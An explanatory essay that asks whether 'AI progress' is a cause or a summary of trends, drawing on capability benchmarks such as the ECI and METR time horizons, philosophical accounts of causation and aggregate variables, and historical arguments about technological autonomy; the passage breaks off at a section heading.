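# Is "AI progress" a cause or a summary of trends?

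## What people mean by "AI progress" and "AI capabilities"

AI progress is the change over time in what the best available artificial intelligence systems can do. A capability is something a given system can do under stated conditions if someone sets it to the task, such as writing a working program, answering a chemistry question or finding a flaw in a web server. Forecasters, company executives and safety researchers often use both terms with causal verbs, as in "progress raises productivity", "progress takes jobs" or "capabilities create risk". Sentences like these leave open whether progress is itself a cause or a summary of what chips, research, money and decisions have produced.

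Writers in 2026 often described AI progress or capabilities as a cause, though sometimes they described progress as an effect. In September Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced far faster since about the summer, "driven primarily by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". His co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 5 November that the speed at which AI progress accelerates "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In August, in the forecasting group AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that the leading AI developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI),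 a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI gives each model. They also mentioned "various other drivers of revenue growth besides capabilities", which implies that capabilities are a driver too. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) treated progress as an effect, estimating that AI itself had sped up the pace of progress 1.7 times.

### Four readings of one sentence

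A plain version of the August claim is "Rising AI capabilities have raised the revenue of AI companies." People can mean at least four things by it.

People who see AI progress as an autonomous force think that capability grows on its own, and that companies, customers and governments adapt to it. In their view, the people involved are interchangeable. If Anthropic had closed in 2024, another firm would have reached the same level of capability at about the same time and earned the revenue instead.

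A more careful speaker treats capability as a macro-variable, a quantity determined by more detailed quantities. Temperature is the usual example. The motion of a gas's molecules determines its temperature, but we can know that heating a gas in a closed vessel raises its pressure without tracking the molecules. On this reading, the sentence means that a given increase in capability would raise revenue by roughly the same amount however it was achieved, if prices and everything else stayed the same.

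The sentence can also be a summary of trends. The speaker then means only that two curves rose together, with revenue growing tenfold for each 15 points, and makes no claim about what would have happened otherwise. Such summaries are useful to forecasters. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that one such trend, despite its flaws, was the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI would automate coding. A published summary can also have effects, but the cause is then what people believe about the trend. The Indian Express reported in April that investors and AI companies studied a chart of AI progress by the evaluation group METR, and that companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips partly in the hope of keeping its line going up.

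Last, "capabilities" may be shorthand for a list of actors and inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic bought chips, hired researchers, trained models and set prices, and other firms decided that the models were worth paying for. A claim that uses this shorthand is only as good as the full account behind it, which anyone who challenges the claim can ask for.

Writers switch between these readings, sometimes within a page. In his September essay, Amodei writes that AI is advancing, but also that "we" are improving the models and need to slow down. Amodei (2026) used the language of actors in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, when he rejected the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster and wrote that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

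The readings differ when a company has models that it has not released. Anthropic had such models when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after eleven weeks with staff inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) mentions three whose training runs ended between July and October. Such models can help Anthropic's own staff, but they earn nothing from sales until customers can buy them. The macro-variable reading of the revenue sentence therefore needs the condition "provided that companies sell what they build", and managers decide whether it holds. The long version already lists their decision.

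### How people measure capability

Most evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For years the usual one was MMLU, a set of questions on subjects from genetics to international law. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 (random guessing gives 25%), GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score higher by answering correctly. Researchers call such a test saturated. Its scores stop rising even if models keep improving, and the harder test that replaces it has a scale with no obvious relation to the old one.

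A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. The simplest way to do this is to set the weights by hand. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, did so in October for version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The index's nine tests cover knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, and each area counts for a quarter of the score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 58, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. More weight on science could have reversed the order, since Astra did better on both science tests.

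To calculate the ECI, Epoch AI infers how hard each benchmark is from the overlapping results of many models, rather than setting weights by hand, and gives each model a score that fits its results across the benchmarks. Epoch compares the ECI to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad ability useful for many tasks. Epoch chose the scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. On 1 September 2026, the highest score in Epoch's table was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The ECI is a poor guide to how well a model does a particular task, because a highly specialised model can score low and still be excellent at its speciality.

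METR measures capability in time. It hired programmers to do software tasks of very different lengths, timed them, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds, and GPT-5's was about three hours. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and even the longest take people only about 30 hours, so few tasks are hard enough to test the model's limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or less might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The ECI and the time horizon moved together for a while. When Epoch launched the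 ECI, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

Each of these scores depends on the test setup as well as the model. The model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and limits. The tester also chooses how much effort the model may use on each problem. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. This is why the definition of a capability has to include the words "under stated conditions".

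Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Forecasters multiply the two to get "effective compute", so a method that halves the compute needed counts as much as doubling the training compute. The AI Futures Project points out that measuring how much compute a method saves at equal capability requires choosing a measure of capability first. An analyst who attributes a rising ECI to better algorithms may therefore be relying on an efficiency estimate that she derived from the ECI itself. The group also calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

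### One model and the frontier

A capability belongs to a single system, such as Claude Fable 5, which people can run, restrict or switch off. The frontier is the best result that any model has reached by a given date, so its progress is a change across successive models rather than within any one of them. Epoch's line since September 2024 runs through 13 models that each held the record when they came out, ten from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. It rises from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. Each model's own score stayed roughly the same, and the line rose because new models, sometimes from a different company, took the record.

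The models people use can improve without the frontier moving. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with an ECI of 161.6, just under the record, so the frontier didn't change. Customers who switched to it from Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 157.7, still got a better model. If revenue depends on what customers can use, a record held by another company's model measures that indirectly.

Even on a single day, "the best AI" may be a composite of several models' top results rather than a system that anyone can run. Claude Opus 5.5 led three of Artificial Analysis's nine tests, and five other models led the remaining six. The apparent pace of progress also depends on which models are counted. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and no other change of pace. In his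 view, that account no longer fits once Anthropic's internal models are included.

This distinction helps in assessing Amodei's September sentence. A particular model can help build its successor because researchers can use it to do research, unlike a line through 13 record scores. According to The Indian Express, METR found that people at Anthropic stayed in control and that much of the speed-up came from their use of models as research assistants. If "AI's growing ability" caused anything here, it did so through the models that Anthropic's staff ran, which need not be the ones on the public frontier.

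### Level, rate and acceleration

The ECI of 162.5 is a level. A rate is the change in the level per year, and Epoch puts the frontier's rate at 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for models without that feature was 6. Acceleration is a change in the rate. METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either way, "AI progress has doubled its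 speed" is a claim about acceleration in one company's models, and it does not mean that those models are twice as good.

The causal claims at the start of this section's subject differ in just this respect.

 McCandlish ties the growth of risk to acceleration. The AI Futures Project ties a level of revenue to a level of capability, and its link amounts to a formula:

revenue = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

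Here E is the current ECI, and R₀ is the revenue at some earlier score E₀. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, the formula predicts that revenue will grow by a factor of 10^(14/15), or about 8.6, every year. If the ECI stopped rising, revenue would stop growing too. The forecasters do not fully trust the formula. They expected growth to slow and used a median of 5 to 7 times a year. They also noted that the formula omits factors such as the share of computing power used to serve customers and the profit margin on that service.

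Amodei's argument for slowing down is about the rate of progress, because he wants capability to rise slowly enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up". A person can accept this and also hold that the danger of any one model depends on its level of capability, though the two claims need different evidence. For example, a model that can break into a bank's computers can do so however long its developers took to build it.

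### Tests for a cause

To intervene on a variable is to change it from outside and see what else changes. Nobody can do this directly to the ECI. A developer trains a model for longer, finds a better method, buys better data or allows more effort per problem, and the score rises as a result. The macro-variable reading requires these ways of raising the score to have much the same effect on whatever capability is supposed to cause, and they may not. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores within 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index at about an eighth of the cost per task, $1.27 against $10.04. The same gain in capability will probably affect sales differently if the model costs eight times as much to use. Philosophers call an intervention ambiguous when it can happen in several ways with different effects, and they disagree about how ambiguous interventions on a variable can be before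 it no longer counts as a cause.

We can test a measure by checking whether it predicts new cases. This is easy with Epoch's line, which Epoch fitted to record models up to June 2026 and which gives a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for a record model released on 1 January 2027. It is harder to predict a model's results on tasks outside the index, or the sales of a product built on the model. Successful predictions would not prove causation, since a falling barometer predicts storms without causing them. Failed predictions would count against using the index as a cause, or even as a summary.

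We can test whether the ECI adds anything to individual measures by using it to forecast revenue. Suppose an analyst already knows each model's coding scores, price and release date. If the ECI still improves her forecast, it captures something those figures miss, but if the coding scores alone do just as well, "capability" is only another name for coding ability. The ECI can't contain more information than all its components together, because they determine its value. But its relation to other quantities can stay the same while the components change, as the relation between temperature and pressure does.

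A measure that passed all these tests would support the macro-variable reading. The autonomous reading also requires that capability would have arrived in much the same way whatever particular companies and governments decided. METR's work at Anthropic suggests how hard the components are to measure, even with access to the company's data. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

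## Can an aggregate be a cause? The philosophical arguments

The macro-variable reading treats AI capability as a cause even though chips, data, methods and staff determine its value. Whether a total or an index can be a cause depends partly on what we mean by "cause". The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation has shaped most of the recent debate.

### Causes and interventions

On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. A barometer shows why he has to define "intervention" strictly. Its needle falls before a storm because low atmospheric pressure causes both the reading and the storm. If someone moves the needle at random, the weather stays the same, so the reading doesn't cause storms. But if they set the needle to match the atmospheric pressure, the readings and the storms will still go together, so moving the needle this way can't show whether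 the reading causes storms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that rule out such cases. The intervention alone must fix the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as when patients recover because a doctor gave them a pill, although the drug in it does nothing. It must not result from anything that affects Y by such a route. Finally, it must leave Y's other causes unchanged.

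An intervention is itself a cause, so this account can't explain causation to someone who has no idea of it. Woodward accepts this, but replies that to find out whether X causes Y, we need only know other causal facts, such as whether the experimenter's action reaches Y by another route. The intervention also doesn't have to be one that anyone can carry out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, though perhaps no physical process could move the moon without also affecting the tides in some other way. We can still use Newton's theory to work out how moving the moon alone would change the tides. So the fact that nobody can set the ECI directly doesn't rule it out as a cause.

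Some philosophers also allow "soft" interventions, which change a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes. An experimenter who gives people money on top of their wages makes a soft intervention on their income. A developer that adds computing power to a planned training run intervenes on the model's capability in a similar way.

Another requirement of the account is harder for an index to meet. The claim "if someone set X to this value, Y would follow" has to hold for every way of setting X to that value in the circumstances of interest. The encyclopedia gives an abstract example in which Y equals 3 only when X is exactly 1.5, and X is in fact 1.5. An interventionist would deny that X's being between 1 and 3 causes Y to be 3, because someone could set X to 2, which is also between 1 and 3, and Y would not be 3. Just as that range covers many exact values with different effects,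 an ECI of 150 covers many combinations of skills, which may also have different effects.

### Setting a total in more than one way

The standard illustration of this problem is about cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol includes both LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. Different diets change the two in different proportions, so trials give conflicting results. Lowering total cholesterol is therefore an ambiguous intervention.

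In their example each kind of cholesterol is either high or low, and the total is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is then 0.1 if the high one is HDL and 0.8 if it is LDL. Their figures imply an overall rate of about 0.48, so a drug that brings someone's total to medium could leave them with about a fifth of the average risk or about two thirds more than the average. Among people whose total is medium without any drug, the rate works out at 0.61 because most of them have high LDL, and neither way of setting the total to medium would produce that rate.

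A randomised trial of one drug would not reveal that another drug with the same effect on the total could have the opposite result. When someone asks what effect a medium total would have, Spirtes and Scheines think the most informative answer is the whole range, 0.1 to 0.8. The person answering could also weight the possible mixtures by how likely they are, or say "can't tell".

The same problem can arise in an index of AI capability. Let the index P equal a + b, where a is coding skill and b is biology skill. Let Y be the monthly income, in millions of dollars, of a service that sells biologists help from AI models, and suppose that Y = 2b. As long as the two skills rise together and stay equal, P also equals 2b, so an analyst who knows only the index can predict the income perfectly.

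Now suppose both skills stand at 10, and developers raise the index by 4.

| What developers do | a | b | P | Actual Y | Y predicted from the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Improve both skills equally | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Improve coding only | 14 | 10 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| Improve biology only | 10 | 14 | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The trend predicts a rise of 4 every time. Income doesn't change if developers improve only coding, and it rises by 8 if they improve only biology. If they raised coding by 6 points but lowered biology by 2, the index would still rise by 4, while income would fall by 4.

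The analyst couldn't have foreseen the problem by collecting more data from the old period, because each value of P in that period came with only one combination of skills. She needs data from a period in which the same value of P came with different combinations. The trend would also be reliable if a single underlying ability drove both skills, which could be tested using the statistics of benchmark scores.

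She might try to save the index by saying that "raising P" means raising it in the way it usually rises. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes an extreme version of this proposal, in which setting an aggregate means waiting for the ordinary course of events to bring it to the chosen value. Under that definition, a mere correlation can count as an effect. Suppose an investment boom pays for both AI training and new biology companies, and the biology companies earn more without using AI. Their income rises with the index, so the definition would wrongly count the index as the cause. People also tend to ask causal questions to find out what would happen if developers or governments did something unusual, and a definition tied to the usual course of events can't be used to answer those questions.

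### The dispute over obesity

Epidemiologists have had a version of this argument about body mass index (BMI), which is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Many observational studies have found a strong effect of obesity on mortality. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) objected that these studies violate a condition called consistency. Roughly, if a woman's BMI happens to be 20, her lifespan must be the same as it would have been if someone had assigned her a BMI of 20. But the studies don't specify how anyone would assign it. Exercise and liposuction can both lower BMI, and they may have different effects on lifespan.

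*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Hernán and Taubman's conclusion that the outcome a person would have if assigned a BMI of 20 is "too vague a concept". On their view, a researcher can't say that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year unless she has in mind a specific way of reducing obesity.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of interventions, disagreed. On the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), he took Hernán and Taubman to imply that people should call soda consumption or lifestyle, rather than obesity, the cause of the harm. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argued that factors such as gender and race have consequences even though they don't fit the experimenter's idea of a cause. In his models, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. To find the effect of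 obesity, he replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone, without having to specify how a real person would come to have that value.

Pearl's method gives a clear answer if obesity itself appears in the equation for lifespan. If fat and muscle appear separately instead, a BMI of 20 doesn't determine lifespan, and replacing an equation doesn't change that. In the example of the biology service, the equation for income contains b but not P. So Pearl's defence of causes that nobody can manipulate is good, but it doesn't extend to an index that mixes components with different effects.

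Hernán and Taubman's strictness also has a drawback. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* points out that high blood pressure, high cholesterol and the BRCA1 gene would no longer count as causes, along with obesity. Epidemiologists would then study only interventions, although they have had great success studying states like these. Pearce and Vandenbroucke, in *Educational note*, treat both events and states as causes, and they distinguish states that someone could modify from those that nobody could. Claims about AI involve both events and states. The release of Claude Opus 5 was an event, and we can ask what would have happened without it. A frontier ECI of 162.5 is a state, and a claim about its effects must explain how it could have been different.

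### When an aggregate is a sound cause

Some aggregates pass the test that total cholesterol fails. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers in their example so that the probability of heart disease is 0.1 when total cholesterol is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high, whichever kind of cholesterol makes up the total. Every way of setting the total to medium then gives a probability of 0.3, so the total has a determinate effect on heart disease. In the same example, HDL also causes a second disease, and the total's effect on that disease still depends on which kind of cholesterol changes. An aggregate can therefore be a well-defined cause of one outcome but not of another, so whether AI capability is a cause can only be answered for a particular outcome.

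This favourable case requires the two kinds of cholesterol to have exactly the same effect, which they generally won't. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that such coincidences don't occur, so anyone who says an aggregate works this way should have a reason to expect the coincidence.

Physicists can justify treating temperature as a cause, even though it is an aggregate. If we heat a gas in a rigid, sealed vessel to a given temperature, the pressure is the same whether we used a flame, an electric coil or a paddle that stirs the gas. In principle, the molecules could have the same average energy but all move parallel to two of the walls, and there would then be almost no pressure on those walls. But collisions between molecules destroy such arrangements almost at once, so reliably that we can predict the pressure from the temperature without knowing how each molecule moves.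 We know of no process that so reliably turns extra coding skill into extra biology skill in AI models.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a general definition of when a coarse causal model matches a detailed one. If we intervene in the detailed model, work out the consequences and then summarise them, we should get the same result as if we had summarised the intervention first and worked out its consequences in the coarse model. In the index example, improving coding by 4 gives P = 24 and Y = 20 in the detailed model. The coarse model, Y = P, gives P = 24 and Y = 24, so it does not match the detailed one.

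It would pass if we allowed only equal improvements in the two skills. Almost any index can therefore satisfy a definition that lets the modeller choose which interventions count, if she chooses narrowly enough. Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). In their stricter versions, the rule that turns detailed states into coarse ones also determines which interventions the coarse model has to get right, so the modeller can't leave out the ones it gets wrong.

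Another way to get a sound aggregate is to group together detailed states that have the same consequences, as Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona do in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015). One of their examples is a brain rhythm. The exact firing times of all the neurons determine whether the rhythm is present, but many different firing patterns produce the same rhythm. If all those patterns have the same consequences, the rhythm is a well-defined cause in the ordinary sense, even though an intervention on it doesn't fix when each neuron fires.

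For an index that is a weighted sum, the condition is simple. Suppose

P = αa + βb

Y = ua + vb

Here α and β are the weights of the two skills in the index, and u and v are their effects on the outcome. A given rise in P has the same effect on Y however developers split it between the skills if, and only if,

u/α = v/β

In the example both weights are 1, but the effects are 0 and 2, so the condition fails. An index that gave coding no weight would satisfy it. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) contains a similar result for quantities that change over time. If the modeller chooses the weights of one sum to suit the effects on another, she can describe an intervention on the first sum without specifying how each part changes.

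But the right weights depend on the outcome. A biology service's revenue and the number of break-ins by hackers probably depend on different mixtures of skills, and one set of weights can't suit both unless the mixtures are proportional. The ECI could still be close enough for one outcome, but Epoch doesn't fit it to revenue, jobs or cyberattacks, so its method doesn't guarantee this.

Exact consistency may also be uncommon outside physics. According to *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), people often talk about macro-variables whose effects depend heavily on how someone changes them, and it is hard to find any consistency condition that such variables meet. In the paper's toy example, X₁ influences Y₁, and Y₂ influences X₂. We then average the two Xs and the two Ys and ask which average causes the other. Someone who can change only X₁ will find that the X average drives the Y average, while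 someone who can change only Y₂ will find the reverse.

Capability and revenue could each raise the other through different components. Suppose better coding skill brings in revenue from programmers, while revenue from consumer subscriptions pays for training that improves biology skill. A researcher who improves coding will see capability raise revenue, a manager who raises subscription prices may see revenue raise capability, and each would be right about the effect of the change she can make.

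### Do the components leave the aggregate anything to do?

Another objection applies even to an aggregate that meets the consistency condition. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed it as an argument about the mind. Suppose a woman's pain seems to make her cry out. Her pain depends on a state of her brain, and that state is enough by itself to cause the cry. The pain is therefore not a cause of the cry, unless the cry has two independent causes, as a man's death does when two fatal bullets hit him at once. The same argument seems to apply to AI. A model's parameters, the prompt and the computer that runs the model are enough to produce a working program, so the model's coding capability would not be a cause of the program.

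Many philosophers objected that this argument would also stop temperature from causing pressure and leave fundamental physics with all the causes. Kim answered that some properties of wholes survive the argument. For example, a ten-kilogram table has causal powers that none of its parts has. His example fits the consistency condition, because the reading on a scale depends only on the table's total mass, not on how that mass is divided among the top and the legs.

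Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including what made the difference and leaving out what didn't. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so the better answer to "what made it peck?" is that the triangle was red. Similarly, a customer who pays for a working program would still have paid if a model with different parameters had written it. The model's ability to write the program made the difference, and its exact parameters are too specific to be the best answer.

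But proportionality doesn't always favour the larger aggregate. In the index example, income depends on biology skill alone, so the index can rise without income changing. Biology skill is more proportional to the effect than P, which includes something irrelevant. By Yablo's principle, the right level of detail depends on the outcome, and it may lie between the parameters of one model and the progress of the whole industry.

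Michael Baumgartner argued that Kim's objection also applies to interventionism. Under Woodward's conditions, an intervention on X must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. But nobody can change a total without changing at least one of its parts, and the parts affect Y themselves. If we count the parts as separate causes, no change to the total is a proper intervention, and even temperature doesn't count as a cause. Woodward replied that the conditions apply to rival causes and that the parts of an aggregate aren't its rivals, so an intervention on the aggregate may change its parts.

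Woodward's reply seems right, since a rule that disqualifies temperature can't help us tell good aggregates from bad ones. But once we let an intervention change the parts, it matters again which parts it changes. This problem of ambiguous interventions affects only some aggregates, so it gives us a special reason to distrust "AI progress", whereas the exclusion argument applies equally to almost everything people call a cause.

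### Whether a capability can explain anything

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a medical candidate explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. "The model passed the coding test because it has the capability to code" is just as circular if the only evidence for the capability is that the model passed the test. An index has the same problem when people use it to explain its own components. For example, a model's ECI can't explain its score on a benchmark that Epoch used to calculate that ECI.

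A common reply is that a capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a vase. A fragile vase would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, developed this view for AI models. Roughly, they say that a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a style of prompt, it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". By "trying" they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output was directed at the task. They don't assume that a model has a will.

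They also give a test for it. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, we can check whether its answer changes when we change 23 to 24, and whether it stays the same when we reword the question but keep the numbers. A model that has been told to answer 57 to everything also gets the original sum right, but it fails the first check, so its correct answer was a coincidence and is not evidence that it can add.

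Tests like this have shown that some claims about capabilities were wrong. BERT, an early language model, scored highly on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from others. Researchers traced much of its success to three simple rules about sentence structure, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples for which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT performed worse. GPT-4 did well on a collection of cause-and-effect pairs that it had largely memorised. In both cases, it was a substantial claim that the model succeeded because it could reason about the task, and the evidence went against it. Molière's candidate would also have made a substantial claim if he had meant that the opium, rather than tiredness, made the patient sleep, because that could have been false.

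The dispositional account doesn't explain why a model has a capability, just as calling a vase fragile doesn't identify what is weak about the clay. Researchers have to look inside the model or at its training to find that out. But the account does answer the objection that explanations citing a capability are empty, if the evidence for the capability includes cases other than the one we want to explain.

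It also separates having a capability from using it. Harding and Sharadin consider a model whose developer filters out all of its harmful output. The model keeps its general ability to produce harmful text, but the model and filter together lack that ability. The filter "masks" the disposition, much as bubble wrap masks a vase's fragility. They make a similar point about training with human ratings, which changes how often a model attempts harmful tasks much more than how well it would do them. Two companies could therefore release equally capable models that cause very different amounts of harm.

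What people can do with a model is a separate question, which Harding and Sharadin leave for other work. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model itself can't create malware. Most claims about productivity, jobs and misuse are about people using models, so even a perfect list of a model's capabilities would give only part of the cause.

Their analysis applies to one model and one task at a time. It supports treating "this model can find flaws in web servers" as a genuine explanation of a break-in. It doesn't show that all such dispositions add up to a single quantity, or that growth in that quantity from one model to the next has effects of its own.

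### When "AI progress caused Y" is well defined

Progress is a change, so someone who claims that AI progress in 2026 raised the revenue of AI companies is comparing what happened with a smaller change or none. She has to say which, and whose models she means. She might mean that revenue would have been lower if no company had offered customers anything better than the best model on sale in December 2025.

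She then has to say how the models might have stayed the same. Perhaps researchers found no better methods, or a chip shortage held up training, or governments ordered a pause. A chip shortage would have reduced revenue even if capability had no effect on it, because companies would also have had less computing power to serve customers. A pause in training might have raised revenue by freeing chips to serve customers. *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?* (2019) discusses the same difficulty for obesity and cancer. If an intervention works through something that affects both, its effect on cancer generally depends on the details of the intervention and only partly captures the effect of obesity itself. So the speaker should leave out changes that also affect revenue in ways other than through capability, or subtract those other effects.

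The remaining changes must all have about the same effect on revenue. If every plausible way of holding capability back would have cut revenue by between 20% and 30%, then "AI progress raised revenue" is true and reasonably precise. If the effects ran from a large fall to a small rise, the claim would be true for some changes and false for others, and the speaker should give the range or name the particular change she means. How much variation is acceptable depends on what the answer is for. An investor may need only the direction of the effect, while a government considering a pause needs to know the effect of a pause in particular.

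The speaker must also fix background conditions such as prices, filters and who may use the models, and keep "AI progress" separate from the outcome. If she counts rising sales as part of progress, the claim is true by definition. A very broad notion of progress, which includes investors, customers and regulators as well as models, has a related problem. Pearl wrote that when a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing remains outside the model to intervene. These conditions don't require that anyone could have stopped progress. Someone who believes technology is autonomous can still say that progress raised revenue, just as we can say that the moon causes the tides.

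When a claim about AI progress fails these conditions, we can often replace it with a narrower one that meets them. In the biology service example, "AI progress raised its income" is true for some ways of raising the index and false for others. "Better biology skill raised its income" is true for every way of raising biology skill, so the owner can use it to decide which improvements to pay for.

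## Technology as an autonomous force: the historical arguments

Historians and social scientists have argued for decades about whether technology is an autonomous force, as some people believe AI progress is. Critics of this idea say that "technology" is too vague to name a cause, and that people who treat it as a cause lose sight of who made the decisions. Defenders point to inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, and to countries that had to adopt their rivals' weapons.

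### How "technology" got its modern meaning

The American cultural historian Leo Marx (2010), in *Technology*, traced the problem to the history of the word. In the seventeenth century, the word meant a field of study or a treatise about the practical arts. Arnold Toynbee did not use it in his lectures on the Industrial Revolution in 1880 and 1881, and the Encyclopaedia Britannica still had no entry for it in 1911. Writers such as Thorstein Veblen began to use it for machines and techniques collectively around 1900, but it became popular only in the 1930s.

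Marx thinks people needed the word "technology" because two things had changed. Franklin and Jefferson had valued inventions as a means to progress, by which they meant freer and more just societies. But in a speech at the opening of a New Hampshire railroad in 1847, Senator Daniel Webster treated the railroad itself as progress. Machines had also become parts of much larger systems. A railroad needed track, stations, telegraph operators, huge investments and standard time zones as well as locomotives. People needed a vaguer word than "machine" to cover all of this.

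This vagueness makes causal claims hard to assess. People who call the railroad a technology usually have the locomotive in mind, though it is a small part of the system. The boundaries of car technology are even harder to define. It might include the factories, dealers, roads and oil industry, and at one time it provided perhaps a sixth of the country's jobs. Marx compares estimating the car's impact on society to estimating the impact of the bones on the human body. If the jobs are part of the technology, they can't also be one of its effects, just as rising sales can't be an effect of AI progress if they are part of it.

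### What an active verb can hide

Marx calls the resulting mistake reification, treating a human activity as though it were a thing. His example is the common claim in American history that the cotton-picking machine transformed the southern economy and set off the migration of black farm workers to northern cities. He objects that historians who make the machine the subject of the sentence draw attention away from the economic and political relations behind the upheaval, including who owned the machines and decided how to use them.

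People also talk about AI as if it acts on its own. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses US senator Bernie Sanders's October 2025 video "AI could wipe out the working class". A title that named who would act would be "Employers could replace most workers with AI systems." A voter who hears this version can ask how much employers would save and which laws might stop them.

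Marx concludes that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." But a machine can be a cause without having aims, just as a drought can ruin a harvest. If farmers would have kept most of their workers without the mechanical cotton picker, then the machine was one cause of the migration, and the farmers' decisions to buy it were another. So Marx's objection to saying that the cotton picker caused the migration is really that this leaves out other causes, such as the farmers' decisions.

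His complaint about technology in general is more serious. We can imagine the American South without mechanical cotton pickers, but nobody can describe a society without technology and compare it with ours, because people use technology in everything they make or do. "AI progress" falls between these two cases. We can compare the actual world with one in which the models stayed as they were in 2024, although, as with the index of coding and biology skill, the result may depend on what held them back.

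In *Big Structures, Large Processes, Huge Comparisons* (1984), the sociologist Charles Tilly made a related objection to the phrase "social change". He listed the belief that social change is one coherent phenomenon among the "pernicious postulates" that social scientists had inherited from the nineteenth century. Cities grew, states became stronger and wage labour spread, but these were different processes that historians have to explain separately. Tilly thought the belief did most harm when researchers' standard methods already assumed it, because they could then rely on it without noticing. AI forecasters run a similar risk when they start with a single capability score for each year, unless one underlying ability drives the different AI skills.

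### Competition as a mechanism

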